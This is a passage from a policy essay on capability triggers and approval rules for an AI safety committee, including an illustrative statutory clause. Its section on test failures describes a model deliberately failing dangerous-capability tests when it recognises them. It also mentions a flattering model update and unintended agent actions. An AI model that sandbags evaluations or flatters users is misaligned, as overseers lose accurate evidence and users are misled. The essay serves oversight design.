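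OpenAI's leaders put the idea more broadly on November 30, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman wanted limits on how smart AI can get "relative to people", which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Perplexity doesn't measure intelligence relative to people very directly. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than people did, though nobody would have called those models smarter than people.

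Perplexity is useful to a safety committee because it is available during pretraining, so the committee could see a limit approaching months before launch. Lorica (2026) also observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

A capability trigger is also better than one that counts computing operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who argues for this because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The American state laws set their threshold at 10^26, so a committee with authority only above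 it might never have reviewed some of the year's most powerful models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless has serious objections to perplexity as a limit. It doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining, so it misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Kaplan still calls the measure an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures.

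The evidence supports the first objection. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that when perplexity stays the same, open models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rise about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

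Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models, or to a world where a cap has made post-training the only way to improve models. Developers would put more effort into post-training in that world, so a cap could slow progress by less than half.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could game the limit. A developer could surely build an extremely capable model that doesn't use the letter Z, but it would predict ordinary text poorly. Suppose 3 tokens in 1,000 contain a Z, and the model gives each a probability of one in a billion. That adds about 0.06 to its loss. If its loss would otherwise be 2, its perplexity would rise from 7.4 to about 7.8. This would put it on the permitted side of a limit at 7.5, while barely reducing its useful ability. An auditor would catch this trick quickly,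 but probably not a subtler choice of training data.

Perplexity may also become less informative as models improve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that the gap between large and small developers' models can shrink when measured by loss but keep growing by other measures. Larsen and colleagues list other problems that Pachocki acknowledges, including that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and that it cannot fall below some unknown floor. They still think limits of this kind would do some good, but less than other proposals for slowing AI.

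Perplexity is probably most useful to a committee as an early warning. If a model's perplexity crossed a set value, the rules could require notice and dangerous-capability tests, and the committee's approval would then depend on the test results.

### When capability tests miss the danger

Those tests can fail too, because a capability trigger depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, but omitting such techniques can have a large effect. With a threshold of 50%, a model that completes 20% of a set of attack tasks on one try would seem safe, but five independent tries at each task would raise its score to 67%.

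A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it could complete 60% of the tasks but deliberately fails whenever it notices that it is being tested, which happens half the time. It would score 30%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes and that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. Repeating the test wouldn't help, so the committee would need other evidence, such as records of what the model does in real work.

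Even an honest, well-elicited score may not show that a model is safe. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that models now reach the top of fixed tests within about a year. A low score on a hard test can show that a model is below a threshold, but a test on which the model scores near-perfectly is too easy to show this.

Developers have started to act before they are certain that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in February that confidently ruling out its automated-research threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had committed to write a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it found the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI also treated "cannot rule out" as the relevant finding for Astra. A statute should use the "cannot rule out" wording, because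 otherwise a developer with weak tests would face fewer reviews than one with good tests.

A developer could also stop testing just short of a threshold or redefine it. Anthropic's July revision narrowed the definition of automated research, but the company declared the threshold met four months later, so the revision doesn't look like evasion. The committee should still control the definition, since another company's management might be less scrupulous.

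However, many harms depend more on access than on capability. GPT-4o's flattery did harm because hundreds of millions of people used the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, took unintended actions on real websites because it had live internet access. Publishing a model's weights gives more people access to it without changing its capability. If capability alone triggered a committee's authority, the committee would have no new reason to review changes in access like these.

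METR's example framework links capability levels to the developer's actions. One level covers a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The hypothetical developer must have strong security before it develops such a model, and must verify users' identities before it offers them the model's advanced hacking abilities. This structure is useful because the capability level determines how strict the rule is and the action determines when it applies.

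### An illustrative clause

The following text is an illustration, which no legislature has proposed. Its numbers are placeholders.

1. The whole committee must approve before the developer publishes a covered model's weights, offers a new covered model to the public, removes a safeguard on which an approval relied, or makes a change that raises any listed risk score by 10% or more over the reviewed baseline.
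2. Two committee members must approve before the developer gives a new covered model to named outsiders for their own work, gives a covered model access to systems that the committee has not approved for it, or makes a change that raises a listed risk score by at least 5% but less than 10%. They must answer within five working days. Their approval does not move the reviewed baseline.
3. The developer must notify the committee on the same day of any other change to a covered model. It may tighten a safeguard, restrict access or return to an approved version on notice alone.
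4. Tests in an isolated environment need no notice.
5. When a model reaches a listed capability level, or the developer cannot show that it has not, the developer must tell the committee within two days. The committee may then halt training. Every action in paragraphs 2 to 4 moves up one level, except those in the second sentence of paragraph 3.
6. If two levels could apply, the developer must follow the stricter one until the committee's staff decide.

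Paragraphs 1 to 4 grade actions by risk, and paragraph 5 adds a trigger based on capability. Silence from the two members in paragraph 2 does not count as approval, because otherwise a busy committee would approve actions by failing to review them. The trigger for internal use depends on permissions, regardless of how many staff have access.

### Eight cases

| Case | Model below every listed level | Model at a listed level, or in doubt |
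|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment of a coding agent that can change shared code | Quick review | Full sign-off |
| Limited preview for 20 companies | Quick review | Full sign-off |
| Public API launch | Full sign-off | Full sign-off |
| Open-weight publication six months later | Full sign-off | Full sign-off |
| Fine-tuned variant that scores 7% above the baseline on a hacking test | Quick review | Full sign-off |
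| Incremental update that makes the model flatter users | Notice only | Quick review |
| Split update: ten steps of 3% each | Two full sign-offs, five quick reviews, three notices | Five full sign-offs, five quick reviews |
| Urgent filter that blocks a new way around the safeguards | Notice only | Notice only |

Most of these results seem right. Claude Mythos Preview would have needed a full vote before any partner used it, assuming its hacking ability was at a listed level, whereas a preview of an ordinary model would wait a week at most. The split update would still require a full vote eventually, because quick approvals don't reset the baseline and the small changes accumulate.

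These triggers fail most clearly on the flattering update. Like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, it raises no listed score, so the developer only has to notify the committee. The committee could use its call-in power, but it would have no reason to do so if the notice described the update as a subtle improvement. Requiring the notice to include any tester's objection would help.

A developer can also still split an update in a way the clause doesn't cover. If ten updates each raise a different risk score by 4%, the developer only has to give notice of each one, although the final model is somewhat more dangerous in ten ways. A limit on the combined rise would fix this, but it would lead to some disagreement about how to add scores for different risks, such as biology and hacking.

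The clause is too strict in other cases. A developer that launches a smaller, weaker version of a model already on sale needs a vote of the whole committee, because the smaller model is new and public. A drafter could borrow the EU code's exception for models at least as safe as one already assessed, but could apply it only to hosted models.

More seriously, paragraph 5 could overload the committee if the capability levels are set too low. Once every leading model has reached a level, every routine change moves up from notice to quick review. For a developer like Anthropic, that could mean 156 or more quick reviews a year. The committee would have to raise the levels as safeguards improved, or approve routine updates in advance under a change plan.

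The clause would do little about a test that staff connect to the internet by mistake, since nobody would tell the committee until somebody noticed. It also applies only to covered models. If the statute defined these by the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, much of Anthropic's 2026 range might fall outside the clause, judging by Kaplan's figures. A drafter should therefore also cover any model whose test results match those of a model above the threshold.

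### Who chooses the level

| Who classifies the action | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Knows the model and can answer in minutes | Gains from choosing a lighter level |
| Committee staff | Work for the people whose authority is at stake | Depend on product teams for information |
| Regulator | Can treat all developers alike | Slow, and sees little of what happens inside a company |

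Companies currently tend to leave safety judgements to management. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy and, with the chief executive, whether a risk assessment is adequate. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the greater transparency of the company's new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

A regulator would be more independent, but it couldn't classify several changes a week at every developer without delaying those changes. It would do better to publish rulings on difficult cases and audit a sample of past decisions.

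NIH has the researcher propose a category and the biosafety committee check it. A safety committee could copy this arrangement by having a product team propose a level for each action and the committee's own staff confirm or change it. The staff should report to the committee, which should also decide their pay and promotion, because otherwise management would still be choosing the level indirectly.

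An outside auditor could then check whether the staff were too lenient. If 10% of notices should have gone to a higher level, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only 2% should have, the chance would fall to 45%, so the auditor would also need to pick out suspicious cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. They would be well placed to do these audits because they could also find actions that nobody had reported.

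When a developer is unsure whether an action needs the committee's approval, the default should depend on whether the action can be undone. A team that can't tell whether sharing weights with thousands of researchers counts as publication should wait for a full vote, because a mistake would be permanent. If the team is unsure whether a new filter tightens safeguards or merely changes them, it should switch the filter on and tell the committee.

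For everything in between, defaulting to the stricter level makes sense only if staff resolve doubts quickly. In the earlier queue example, a committee with ten clear cases a year takes an average of about 23 days to decide each one. If ten doubtful cases also go to full review, the average rises to 61 days. If staff screen the doubtful cases first and find that only three need a full vote, the average is about 28 days.
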